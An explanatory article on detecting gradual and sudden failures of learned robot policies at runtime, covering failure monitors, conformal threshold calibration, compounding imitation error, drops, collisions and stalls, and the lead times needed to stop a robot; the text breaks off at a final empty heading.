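# Gradual drift and sudden hazardous failures in learned robot policies

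## How is a learned robot policy watched for failure while it runs?

A learned robot policy is a program that turns camera images and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, into motion commands. Engineers train it mostly by imitation learning, using recordings of people steering a robot through a task. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that also takes a written instruction and can attempt many tasks. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a failure detector for VLAs, put their success rates at 80 to 90% on tasks seen in training but only 30 to 60% on new ones.

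Some failures build up over many steps, as when an arm stalls, repeats the same motion or accumulates small position errors. Others happen within a few steps, such as a collision, a dropped object or a burst of erratic motion. To stop a robot in time, engineers add a monitor, a second program that runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm. A common rule of thumb is to base the alarm on the monitor's latest reading for sudden failures and on an accumulated or trend-based reading for slow ones. Whether this rule holds depends partly on what the monitor can read and how often.

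### One run, step by step

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on several tasks. In one, a simulated arm was told to put the largest bowl into the left compartment of a bowl drainer. A run (papers often call it a rollout) is one attempt at a task, from the start to success, a stop or the time limit.

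At the start of the run, the policy takes in an image from a camera overlooking the scene, an image from a camera at the wrist, and the instruction. It uses these to predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future motions (eight in this case). The arm executes the motions at 20 per second, so each chunk takes 400 milliseconds. Then the policy takes in fresh images and predicts the next chunk. Each prediction is a re-planning step, and a 20-second run contains 50 of them.

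Policies differ in how much of a chunk they execute. Of the three policies in *FailureSpot* (2026), π0 predicts 50 actions and executes the first 5, π0-FAST predicts 10 and also executes 5, and OpenVLA predicts and executes one at a time. Each new chunk from π0 covers 45 time steps that the previous chunk also covered. A monitor can compare the two plans for those steps, and a large disagreement can be a sign of trouble. OpenVLA's predictions do not overlap, and neither do those of the variant OpenVLA-OFT as *PAIR* (2026) describes it, since the robot there executes all eight actions of a chunk before the policy predicts again.

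The loop also limits what a monitor can detect. While the arm executes a chunk, the policy receives no new images, and most monitors compute only one score per re-planning step. A collision that begins just after a prediction cannot affect the score until the next prediction. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. In the simulation of Podolinsky and colleagues, the policy needs 54 milliseconds per prediction on a desktop graphics card, and their monitor adds 0.12 milliseconds.

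### What the monitor reads

The most obvious data to monitor are the camera images. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) use them to measure how unfamiliar the current scene is. They train a small neural network on successful runs to reproduce the outputs of a second small network, whose weights are random and fixed. The two networks' outputs match on familiar scenes but diverge on unfamiliar ones, so the distance between them serves as the score.

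However, policies sometimes succeed in unfamiliar scenes, so a detector that measures only novelty can raise false alarms. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) changed the size of the box in a box-closing task. Three detectors that scored only how much the scene differed from earlier successful runs raised an alarm in every run that the policy completed.

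A monitor can also use the policy's internal features, the numbers its neural network computes between image and action. *SAFE* found that in one VLA, the features of failing runs gathered in the same region even when the tasks differed. It trains a small network on successful and failed runs to turn the features into a single score. On tasks held out from that training, a failed run had a higher peak score than a successful one about 78% of the time, averaged over four simulated test settings, where guessing would give 50%. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) removes the need to collect failed runs for training by measuring how unusual the features are compared with those of the policy's training data. It also checks the overlap between successive chunks.

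Many policies are random by design, so the same images can lead to different action chunks. A monitor can draw several chunks at one re-planning step and measure their spread. Spread alone is a misleading sign of failure, since an arm may sensibly pass an obstacle on either side. Römer and colleagues therefore use entropy, which stays low when the samples fall into a few tight groups and rises when they scatter. Agia and colleagues instead compare the samples from two consecutive re-planning steps over the period that both sets cover. Drawing more samples takes time, and *SAFE* reports that drawing ten chunks instead of one slowed π0 by a factor of 1.52 and π0-FAST by a factor of 2.21.

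Force and touch sensors register contact directly. Some earlier monitors that Agia and colleagues review combined touch with cameras and joint readings. The detectors described above do not use touch, which probably makes them worse at detecting collisions and slipping grasps.

Whatever the source, the result is usually one failure score per re-planning step, a number that should be higher when the policy is failing but need not be a probability. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) separates the work into two stages. The first condenses images, robot state and planned actions into the score, and the second decides when the score is high enough for an alarm. An engineer can change one stage and keep the other, so the same score can be used with a rule based only on the latest value or one that adds up many values.

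### Alarms, delays and lead times

An alarm sounds when the score, or the sum of scores if the rule uses one, exceeds a threshold. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the threshold is 0.70 and the run with the bowl goes wrong.

| Time | Re-planning step | Event | Failure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 s | 9 | The arm carries the bowl normally | 0.21 |
| 4.0 s | 10 | The bowl begins to slip | 0.30 |
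| 4.8 s | 12 | The bowl tilts in the fingers | 0.58 |
| 5.2 s | 13 | The alarm sounds | 0.74 |
| 6.8 s | 17 | The bowl falls | 0.93 |

The detection delay is the time from the start of the trouble to the alarm, here 1.2 seconds or three steps. The lead time is the time from the alarm to the harm, or to a state from which the robot cannot recover, here 1.6 seconds or four steps. Together they make up the 2.8 seconds between the first slip and the fall. No alarm rule can lengthen that interval, so each extra step used to gather evidence shortens the lead time by one step. If the bowl had slipped and fallen within 0.3 seconds, the whole event could have happened between two re-planning steps.

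Published "detection times" usually measure neither quantity. Agia and colleagues, Römer and colleagues and *SAFE* all measure time from the start of the run, so a figure can be low because failures begin early or because the detector is quick. The averages also aren't comparable, because *SAFE* counts a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run, while Römer and colleagues leave missed failures out.

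Podolinsky and colleagues come closer to measuring whether a warning is useful. They label each failed run with a failure time, which is when the responsible mistake becomes apparent or when a human operator would take over. They count a detection as early only if the alarm comes by then. If a robot behaves plausibly but is too slow, the failure time is the end of the run, so any alarm during that run counts as early.

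Two rates describe a monitor's performance over many runs. The detection rate is the share of failed runs in which the alarm sounds. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which it sounds at least once. This rate is hard to keep low because every step is another chance for a false alarm. If a healthy score had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold at each step, independently of the other steps, the alarm would sound in about 40% of successful runs of 50 steps. Judging a monitor requires both rates and the timing of its alarms. Römer and colleagues point out that a detector that flags every run at its first step has a perfect detection time, while one that waits until the last step is likely to be accurate but too late to prevent anything.

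### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Engineers set the threshold for most monitors from successful runs alone, using a method called conformal calibration, because failures are hard to collect and vary a great deal. When Xu and colleagues ran one policy on one task, placing a square on a peg, the robot dropped the square early in some runs and late in others, left it tilted in several different ways, or never picked it up.

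In its simplest form, which Podolinsky and colleagues use for their main comparison, the method needs only the highest score of each of M successful runs that played no part in training the monitor. The engineer chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate α, sorts the M values from lowest to highest, and takes as the threshold the value in position

k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For M = 50 and α = 0.1 the product is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th smallest value, or the fifth highest.

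The proof uses the rank of each run's highest score. If a new successful run arises under the same conditions as the fifty calibration runs, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the joint ranking. The alarm sounds only if that score is above the 46th calibration value, and so in the top five places, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%. The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new run. Without it, the formula would select the 45th value, and the chance of a false alarm would be 6/51, or 11.8%. Each run counts as one data point because, as Agia and colleagues explain, successive moments within a run depend on one another, so treating them as separate data points would invalidate the proof. The scores do not need to follow a bell curve or any other known distribution. Several detectors, including *SAFE*, replace the constant threshold with one that varies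 during a run.

A stricter target needs more data. For α = 0.05, the formula requires at least 19 successful runs, because with fewer the position k exceeds M and no finite threshold qualifies. Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95% quantile in their test on a real robot, but they had ten runs. With ten, even a threshold at the highest observed score guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 11, about 9%. The bound also holds only on average across possible calibration sets. With fifty runs and α = 0.1, about 90% of sets give a true false-alarm rate between 4% and 17%.

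The bound assumes that new successful runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not hold in a different kitchen, with a new camera position or on an unfamiliar task. It also doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches failures, because the calculation uses no failed runs, and even a score made of random numbers would satisfy it.

Podolinsky and colleagues measured both weaknesses across fourteen splits of a set of simulated tasks into familiar and unfamiliar ones. With a target of 10%, the false-alarm rate averaged 9.3% on familiar tasks and 15.6% on unfamiliar ones. With a target of 30%, the averages were 28.6% and 56.9%. At the 10% target, the monitor caught 53% of failures on familiar tasks by the time they occurred, and 35% on unfamiliar ones. They also tested a stricter procedure that also uses failed runs and sets a threshold only if the data support both a false-alarm target and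 a detection target. With a false-alarm target of 10%, it could not certify even a modest detection rate in seven of the fourteen splits.

### The simulated benchmarks

Much of the evidence on monitors comes from simulation, where failures do no damage, and two benchmarks recur. LIBERO has 130 manipulation tasks, grouped into suites that vary the objects, their arrangement, the goal and the length of the task. *SAFE* and several later detectors use its suite of ten long tasks. *RoboCasa* (2024) simulates household kitchens. Its successor, *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026), has 365 tasks in 2,500 kitchens, and most of its human demonstrations last 10 to 60 seconds.

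Policies now rarely fail on the standard LIBERO benchmark but often fail on RoboCasa365. One policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO runs and in 80.03% of runs on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the lighting, camera, layout and other conditions. Podolinsky and colleagues had to obstruct the main camera's view in half of their runs on the ten long LIBERO tasks to get enough failures. On RoboCasa365, the best of four policies that Nasiriany and colleagues trained on 300 tasks at once averaged 20% success.

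These failure rates affect how far an operator can trust an alarm. A monitor that detects 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successful runs would give 26 correct alarms and 97 false ones in 1,000 standard LIBERO runs with the policy from *RoboSeed*. In 1,000 RoboCasa365 runs with the best policy on that benchmark, it would give 640 correct alarms and 20 false ones.

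## Which failures build up slowly and which strike at once?

### Stalls, position errors and loops

In a stall, the arm stops making progress even though the policy still issues commands. According to Agia and colleagues, this can happen when the policy's output barely changes from step to step, which holds the arm in place. A stall can begin at the start of a run or follow a mistake. *Failing Forward* (2026) sorted 424 failures of VLAs by their earliest cause, and in 96 of them (22.6%) the robot never attempted the task. In the real-robot logs of *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a policy without memory could miss a grasp and then remain out of sync with the scene until the time limit.

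Errors in position and orientation can accumulate while the arm still appears to be doing the right thing. *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code* (2026) shows an arm that heads for the correct block but arrives slightly to one side, so the gripper closes beside it. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) traces missed grasps and slips on small features, such as a zipper tab, mostly to misalignments of less than a centimetre or errors in wrist rotation. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested four policies on a low-cost tabletop arm, where play in the joints, control delays and imperfect camera calibration produce small errors that can add up over a long task.

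A robot stuck in a loop keeps moving but repeats itself. *ActiveArena* (2026) describes a task in which a robot arranges a large, a medium and a small block. The VLA π0.5 kept handling the medium block instead of moving on to the small one. In another task, the robot had to inspect the colour on the back of an object and then place the object in the matching area. Once the colour was out of view, π0.5 kept returning to the inspection and never completed the placement.

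### How small mistakes compound

Imitation learning trains a policy only on the states (arrangements of robot and objects) that human demonstrators reached. A small mistake takes the robot slightly outside that set. The policy has less relevant training data there, so its next mistake is likely to be larger and take the robot further away. Researchers call this compounding error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Suppose that a run lasts T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that in the states the expert visits, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with average probability ε. Then

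J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J(π) is the expected total cost of a run by the policy and J(π*) that of a run by the expert.

One factor of T arises because the policy can make a mistake at any of T steps, so its chance of leaving the expert's path at some point is at most Tε. The other arises because, after the first mistake, the policy may be in unfamiliar states for the rest of the run and incur the full cost of 1 at each of up to T steps. Doubling the length of a run therefore quadruples the limit on the extra cost. With an error rate of 1%, the limit is 25 for 50 steps and 100 for 100 steps.

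The bound is a worst case, but some problems do show quadratic growth, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In one example, from Kääriäinen (2006), a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one and errs 1% of the time when the previous item is correct. When it has to use its own predictions as input, the formula gives an average of 9.4 wrong items out of 50, compared with 0.5 if each error stayed isolated.

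The extra cost grows much more slowly if mistakes are easy to undo. Ross and colleagues show that it is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. A gripper that closes beside a block can rise and try again, so u is small. If the block has fallen off the table, u can be as large as the cost of failing for the rest of the run. In this second bound, however, ε refers to mistakes in the states that the policy itself reaches, and ordinary imitation learning provides no data from those states. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed running the policy, asking the expert what to do in the states it reaches, and retraining the policy on the answers.

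Both bounds count any departure from the expert's action as a mistake. That makes sense for a choice among a few options, but motion commands are continuous, and a learned policy almost never reproduces one exactly. By this measure the policy errs at almost every step, so ε is close to 1 and the bounds are too loose to be useful.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, looked at the size of errors instead. They constructed systems that seem easy to control, in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. They then considered policies that respond smoothly to the current state, have no memory, and add at most random noise that is the same in every state. For any training method that produces such a policy, there is at least one of these systems in which the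 expected extra cost is at least proportional to

1.05^H × ε,

up to a fixed ceiling. Here H is the number of steps and ε is the size of error that a good method can achieve on the expert's own states. Over 100 steps, the factor 1.05^H is about 130.

The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, whose corrections keep that system stable but would destabilise the other. A policy that imitates the demonstrations well therefore risks applying the wrong corrections, which make small errors grow. Sending no commands would keep both systems stable but would not imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing gave larger errors at first but eventually outperformed every learned policy.

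The figure of 1.05 applies to the constructed systems and does not predict how fast a real arm drifts. The theorem also excludes many current policies, because they predict chunks of actions or use diffusion, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than a standard one, and executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error further.

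How much chunks help depends on the physics. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that they can prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system damps errors by itself. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) assumes only smooth, deterministic physics and finds that errors can still grow in proportion to (k + 1)^(H/k) over H steps for chunks of k actions. That is a factor of 2 per step for single actions and about 1.32 for chunks of eight, so chunks slow the exponential growth but do not stop it. A policy that acts on older observations at every step gets the same benefit, which suggests that making fewer decisions is not the main reason chunks work.

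In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested whether a robot arm and the objects it handles damp errors by adding a small error to a single command at many points in twelve simulated tasks. In most states, the resulting deviation neither clearly grew nor clearly shrank over the next 24 steps. Where there was a clear trend, growth was much more common than shrinkage, and re-planning rarely made the deviation shrink. These results suggest that policies should not rely on the physics to damp errors. They also give little support to the idea that errors grow exponentially without limit, since deviations typically levelled off after the first few steps.

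### Why a policy can repeat a failed grasp indefinitely

A loop returns a robot to an earlier state, unlike compounding error, which takes it into new ones. Many policies predict each chunk of actions from their current inputs alone, with no record of earlier steps. If the gripper closes beside a block and comes up empty without moving it, the scene looks the same as it did before the attempt, and the policy has no information that the attempt took place.

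A policy without randomness will then repeat the same motion and keep missing until the time limit or an outside disturbance ends the loop. Adding randomness lets the policy break the loop, but each attempt is no more likely to succeed than the last. If the chance of success is p, the chance of n misses in a row is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.2, about a third of runs would still be failing after five attempts.

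*MemBodied* (2026) isolates this effect in a task where a robot inserts two batteries and tests whether they are the right way round. After a failed test, the meter's needle returns to rest, so the image no longer shows which arrangement the robot tried. A policy without memory inserted both batteries in 20 of 50 runs, and one with memory did so in 23 of 50. The policy without memory then completed the task in 8 of its 20 runs and made a median of four further attempts after a failed test. The policy with memory completed 20 of its 23 runs, usually within one further attempt. Because both policies inserted the batteries about equally often, the later gap is good evidence that missing memory caused the repetition.

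Something similar happens in robots controlled by a large language model that chooses one action at a time. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) studied such a robot on a mechanical puzzle in which a failed attempt to move a joint leaves the scene unchanged. Success rates were lower in conditions with more repetitive loops (correlation −0.69). Moderate noise in the robot's observations seemed to reduce looping, which fits the explanation because noise makes identical scenes look different. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and this robot did not use the kind of motion policy described here.

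Memory helps only if the policy has learned to use it. In *Explicit Language Memory*, the policy keeps a written record of the task. After a failed grasp, it could note that the object was not secure, reopen the gripper and try again. According to the paper, doing this reliably will require demonstrations of many different failures and recoveries, which ordinary training data rarely contain.

### Drops, collisions and erratic motion

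Many drops begin with a poor grasp. In *MemBodied*, the policy with memory failed 30 runs of the battery task, and in 25 of them it dropped a battery during pickup or insertion. Other drops happen when the robot lets go too early. *Experiences from Benchmarking* describes a sponge that landed on the rim of a pot instead of inside, and attributes such errors to the gripper opening before the object is firmly supported or while it is misaligned with its target.

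A drop is sudden because friction has a limit. Two fingers pressing on an object from opposite sides can hold it up as long as

2μF ≥ mg,

where F is the force of each finger, μ is the coefficient of friction and mg is the object's weight. A 300-gram cup with μ = 0.5 needs about 2.9 newtons from each finger. At 3.5 newtons the cup stays still, and at 2.5 newtons it slides. A small change in force near the limit decides between a secure grip and a fall.

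Contact has a similar effect on position errors. An arm that is a centimetre off course in free air meets no resistance. If its target lies a centimetre below the surface of a table, the table stops the arm and the controller pushes against it, with a force of 20 newtons if the controller behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre. An error can therefore be harmless until it suddenly causes a collision. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about planning errors, which can stay hidden through several steps of a task until the robot touches something.

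Erratic motion often comes from the policy's own randomness, which can make successive action chunks follow different plans. *SEAM* (2026) gives the example of an object that a robot could grasp from above or from the side. Either plan would work alone, but if one chunk starts the approach from above and the next continues as if from the side, the arm lurches between them. Agia and colleagues warn that such conflicts can cause collisions.

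The obvious remedies for jumps between plans have drawbacks. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) explains that executing only a few actions from each chunk makes these jumps more likely, while executing many makes the robot slower to react to new information. Averaging the old and new chunks smooths the motion but can produce poor actions. For instance, the average of a path to the left of an obstacle and a path to the right may lead straight into it. Unfamiliar conditions make the problem worse, and Xu and colleagues report that jitter is frequent in them.

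### How often each kind occurs

The most useful failure counts come from real robots, since simulators may not reproduce slipping and contact well. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) ran four policies on an industrial-quality arm that moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Each run (an "episode" in the paper) involved several items, with a time limit of 30 seconds per item. The operator did not know which policy was running and could intervene only by triggering a safety stop. The failure counts over all 599 runs were as follows.

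| Policy | Drops outside the workspace (share of operations) | Safety stops (share of episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| ACT | 5.7% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 4.9% | 12.2% |

Timeouts were far more common, occurring in 64 to 89% of episodes depending on the policy. The more than tenfold difference between the timeout and drop rates overstates the gap, because drops are counted per operation (the handling of one item) and an episode contains several operations. Episodes averaged about 4.4 timed placements. If each episode consisted of that many independent operations, roughly 15 to 23% of episodes would have had at least one drop outside the workspace. The true share may differ because operations in the same episode are correlated, but it is probably well above 5%. Including drops inside the workspace would raise it.

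Not every timeout is a slow failure either. The best policies took about seven times as long per item as a person steering the same robot, so some runs probably ended while the robot was still working properly. For this reason, Arkhangelskiy treats timeouts as slow but recoverable. Safety stops are equally hard to classify, because operators stop the robot when they see danger, which could have developed quickly or slowly. The frequency of safety stops is also uncertain. The main results of *PhAIL* give 2.0 to 18.6% of episodes, although the definition appears to be the same.

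Yu and Qiu examined 320 real-robot runs, of which 181 failed. They found repetitive loops in 171 of the failed runs and unstable grasps, which include slips and failures to pick up the object, in 171, so at least 161 runs had both. (Yu and Qiu say they gave each failed run a single main category, but their counts overlap.) The policies recovered from only 3 to 31% of the failures that occurred during the runs. Because looping and unstable grasps usually occurred in the same failed run, at least on this robot, it makes more sense to ask how one leads to the other than which is more common.

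### Speed, severity and reversibility

"Gradual" describes how fast a failure develops and "hazardous" describes how much harm it does, so a failure can be both. Whether the robot can recover without help is a third, separate property.

Published classifications divide failures differently. *PhAIL* divides outcomes by reversibility, so an item lost outside the workspace counts as a permanent failure and a timeout does not. Kim and colleagues include both physical harm and unrecoverable task states in their definition of safety, but list them separately. Agia and colleagues consider erratic behaviour more urgent than a lack of progress because it can be dangerous. Their division often works, but it links how quickly a failure develops to how severe it is, and one does not always predict the other.

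| Failure | Onset | Harm | Can the robot recover alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm stalls in front of a drawer | Slow | Low | Often |
| The gripper keeps closing beside a block | Slow | Low | Yes, if it changes its approach |
| A battery falls back into the bin | Sudden | Low | Yes |
| A battery rolls off the table | Sudden | Low | No |
| A glass falls and breaks | Sudden | High | No |
| The arm slowly crushes a carton | Slow | High | No |

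How quickly a failure develops affects how the score changes, and therefore which alarm rule is likely to detect it. The failure's severity and reversibility determine how much harm results from a late alarm. Several common cases show why it helps to consider speed separately from severity and reversibility.

A grip that loosens over several seconds until a cup falls is a slow failure with a sudden end, because the trouble began when the grip started to weaken. A monitor can treat the failure as slow only if its sensors detect the loosening. A force sensor in the fingers would register a steady decline, but a camera might show nothing until the cup moved, in which case the failure would be sudden for a monitor that relies on the camera.

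In a drop followed by a long stall, the sudden failure comes first. A robot may lose a block on the way to a box and then continue the motion with an empty gripper. Yu and Qiu call this a state mismatch, because the policy acts as if an earlier step had succeeded. If the run then times out, a record of final outcomes shows only a slow failure. *Failing Forward* would classify the run by its earliest mistake, while *PhAIL* could count it once as a drop and once as a timeout. For monitoring, treating the drop and the stall as two failures is more useful. An alarm during the stall comes too late to prevent the drop, but it can still save the rest of the task if the block is intact and within reach.

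Persistent jitter is harder to classify. Each jerk lasts a step or less, and Agia and colleagues count jitter as erratic behaviour, but they also describe it as an inconsistency only marginally larger than usual throughout a run. One violent jerk is a sudden failure, but mild jitter resembles a slow one because no single jerk need be harmful or even unusual, and the sign of trouble is how long the jerks continue.

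The slow push fits the usual division worst. Suppose an arm is closing a drawer with a carton in the way. If the target position moves forward by one millimetre per re-planning step and the controller has the stiffness given above, the force on a rigid obstacle rises by two newtons per step and reaches 50 newtons after 25 steps. A soft carton would give way and slow the rise, but it could still be crushed. The failure is slow, because the motion is smooth and no single step looks unusual. It is also harmful and irreversible, and a monitor that waited for the run to exceed its normal length would raise the alarm only after the damage.

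## How much warning does each kind of failure give?

An alarm prevents harm only if it leaves enough time to respond. The available lead time runs from the first sign that a monitor can detect to the harm itself. The required lead time is the time the whole system needs to respond to that sign:

required lead time = sensing + computing + reaction + braking + margin.

Sensing is the wait for the next image or other sensor reading, and computing is the time needed to turn that reading into a score. Reaction is the delay before a controller or a person responds to the alarm. Braking is the time the robot takes to stop, and the margin covers errors in the other estimates.

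### How long a response takes

In the simulated set-up of Podolinsky and colleagues, the wait for a new image is at most 400 milliseconds, and the policy then takes 54 milliseconds to compute. Other monitors run much less often. *Recova* (2026), a system that helps robot arms recover from failures, checks for trouble on its real robot once every 10 seconds.

Stopping the arm takes a few tenths of a second. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) uses a stopping time of 400 milliseconds, taken from the maker's manual, for a small UR3 arm moving at 0.5 metres per second. If it brakes evenly, the arm travels another 10 cm in that time. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 64 cm in the same time, which accounts for most of the 80 cm the system keeps between people and the robot.

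*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a faster example, a UR10e arm that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100 milliseconds, over a distance of 50 mm. Those figures imply a starting speed of about 1 metre per second if the arm slows at a constant rate. The example also lists a top speed of 5 metres per second, and stopping from that speed would probably take longer. Stopping times depend on speed, load and how far the arm is extended, so engineers need the values for their own robot. Manufacturers publish these values. For example, Universal Robots' *UR5e User Manual* (2022) has a chapter on stopping times and distances.

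Human response times vary much more. People take a fraction of a second to press a stop button after a signal, and the button itself can add a delay. *Athena* (2026), which describes a tracked rescue robot, reports a thousand tests of a radio stop button in each of five settings. The button's delay was normally about as long as a human reaction and at worst twice as long.

Taking over the task is slower, because the person has to look at the scene, understand what went wrong and pick up the controls. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that human takeover requires a known upper limit on the handover delay, and that an alert alone does not make a robot safe. People may also wait on purpose. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a participant supervising a mobile robot waited 10 to 20 seconds when it got stuck against a wall, because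 the robot sometimes freed itself. Waiting that long is sensible when a robot is stuck, but it would be far too slow if a cup were slipping.

The examples below use two required lead times. An automatic stop takes about 1.05 seconds: 0.4 for the longest wait for an image, 0.05 for computing, 0.4 for braking and 0.2 as a margin. The controller's own reaction time is small enough to ignore. For a human takeover, the examples replace the braking time with an assumed 5 seconds, for a total of about 5.65 seconds.

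### Slow failures: the growth of the error sets the warning

Suppose an arm's position error starts at 1 mm, the task fails at 10 mm, and the monitor can detect errors of 3 mm or more. If the error grows by a constant 0.1 mm per re-planning step, failure comes (10 − 3)/0.1 = 70 steps after detection. At 0.4 seconds per step, that is 28 seconds of warning.

If the error instead grows by a fixed proportion g per step, the number of steps is

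n = ln(10/3) / ln(1 + g).

If the error grows by 5% per step, the rate in the theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues, n is about 25 steps, or 10 seconds. If it grows by 50% per step, n is about 3 steps, or 1.2 seconds. All three errors start at the same size and build up over several steps, so all three would count as drift, but the longest warning is more than twenty times as long as the shortest.

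A more sensitive monitor adds the least warning when errors grow fastest. Detecting an error at 1.5 mm instead of 3 mm would add 15 steps of warning with constant growth and 14 with growth of 5%, but fewer than two with growth of 50%. It would also cause more false alarms, because small errors are common in healthy runs. In Goyal's tests, deviations typically levelled off after a few steps, and an error that levels off at 4 mm would trigger an alarm in this example without causing a failure.

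Waiting for the next check can also use up the warning time. If checks are 10 seconds apart, as in *Recova*, an error growing by 5% per step could go from 3 mm to 10 mm between them.

### Sudden failures: the event can fit between two images

An object that falls from a height h without much air resistance lands after √(2h/g) seconds, where g is now the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. From 30 cm, that is 0.25 seconds. An object would have to fall almost 80 cm to take the full 400 milliseconds between two predictions. If an object slips from the gripper at a random moment in that interval and falls 30 cm, there is a 38% chance that the policy receives no image before the object lands.

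An image of the object in mid-air would not help much, because stopping the arm does not stop the object. A useful warning has to come before the release, from a precursor such as a slip.

| Failure | Available lead time | Enough for an automatic stop (1.05 s)? | Enough for a human takeover (5.65 s)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error grows by 0.1 mm per step | 28 s | Yes | Yes |
| Error grows by 5% per step | 10 s | Yes | Yes |
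| Error grows by 50% per step | 1.2 s | Barely | No |
| Object falls 30 cm | 0.25 s | No | No |

A collision gives more warning if the obstacle is visible in advance. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 20 cm during the longest wait for an image, almost 3 cm while the computer works and 10 cm while braking. The monitor must therefore recognise the danger while the obstacle is still about 33 cm away, plus any safety margin. If a person's hand enters the arm's path 15 cm away, this monitor cannot prevent contact.

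A monitor's deadline for preventing a failure can also fall well before the failure is visible. Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, measured this deadline for a robot that carries a loose object on a flat plate at full speed. They replayed each failed motion with an emergency stop at different moments, using binary search to find the last moment at which a stop still kept the object on the plate. A stop one time step later was too late, and inertia carried the object off. They repeated the procedure on a physical robot.

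### An early-warning test with vision-language models

Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues used the distinction between available and required time to judge warnings in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (November 2026). They tested three general-purpose vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Without any training for the task, the models classified each moment in recordings of mobile robots driving among people and obstacles as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The recordings contained 25 sequences with 34,912 frames. The models received between 2 and 32 recent camera images, and in some settings also the robot's speed and laser distance readings.

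The correct labels were based mostly on distance. In one of the three datasets, a moment was labelled unsafe if the robot touched something or came within 0.6 metres of a pedestrian, and potentially unsafe if it came within 1.2 metres. An "unsafe event" is therefore often a close approach rather than a collision.

An answer of "potentially unsafe" counted as a warning, and its lead time ran from the warning to the start of the unsafe event. The formula for the required time begins at the warning, so it has no separate terms for sensing and computing:

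required lead time = reaction time + v/a + margin,

where v is the robot's speed and a its deceleration, so that v/a is the braking time. Farooq and colleagues then allowed a further interval A, which they varied from 1 to 5 seconds. A warning was

- too late if it came before the event but with less than the required time left,
- actionable if it came with at least the required time left, but no more than A seconds beyond that,
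- too early if it came before that window, and
- missed if it came only once the event had begun, or not at all.

For example, a hypothetical robot moving at 1 metre per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 1 second to stop. With half a second each for reaction and margin, the required time is 2 seconds. If A is 3 seconds, a warning is actionable between 2 and 5 seconds before the event.

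The recordings contained 86 unsafe events. The table below shows five of the 24 warning settings the researchers tested, all with A at its most lenient value, 5 seconds.

| Model and input | Actionable | Too early | Too late | Missed | Frames classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 | 66% |
| InternVL, 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 | 54% |
| InternVL, 30 images and sensor data | 17 | 51 | 16 | 2 | 57% |
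| Qwen, 6 images and sensor data | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 | 70% |
| Qwen, 32 images and sensor data | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 | 73% |

The best setting gave an actionable warning for 22% of events, but this share fell to 10% with A at 1 second. Most warnings were too early. A too-early warning still leaves enough time to stop, and in the best setting 68 of the 86 events had a warning with at least the required time left. However, a robot that stops long before any danger will stop very often.

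Some of the high coverage probably comes from models that warn often. Calling every frame safe would have been correct 72% of the time, and the two settings that missed only two events were correct much less often. The count of warnings also covers only the 86 events, so it does not show how often a model warned and no event followed. However, the "too early" category may be too strict. In the crowded outdoor recordings, the researchers labeled about half of all frames potentially unsafe, so even a perfect classifier could have given its first warning long before an event.

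The figures also depend on the assumed reaction time, deceleration and margin, whose values Farooq and colleagues do not report. The tests used recordings, so no robot responded to the warnings. The results are therefore more useful for deciding how to judge a warning than for estimating how much warning a robot arm would get.

### Why published lead times are not comparable

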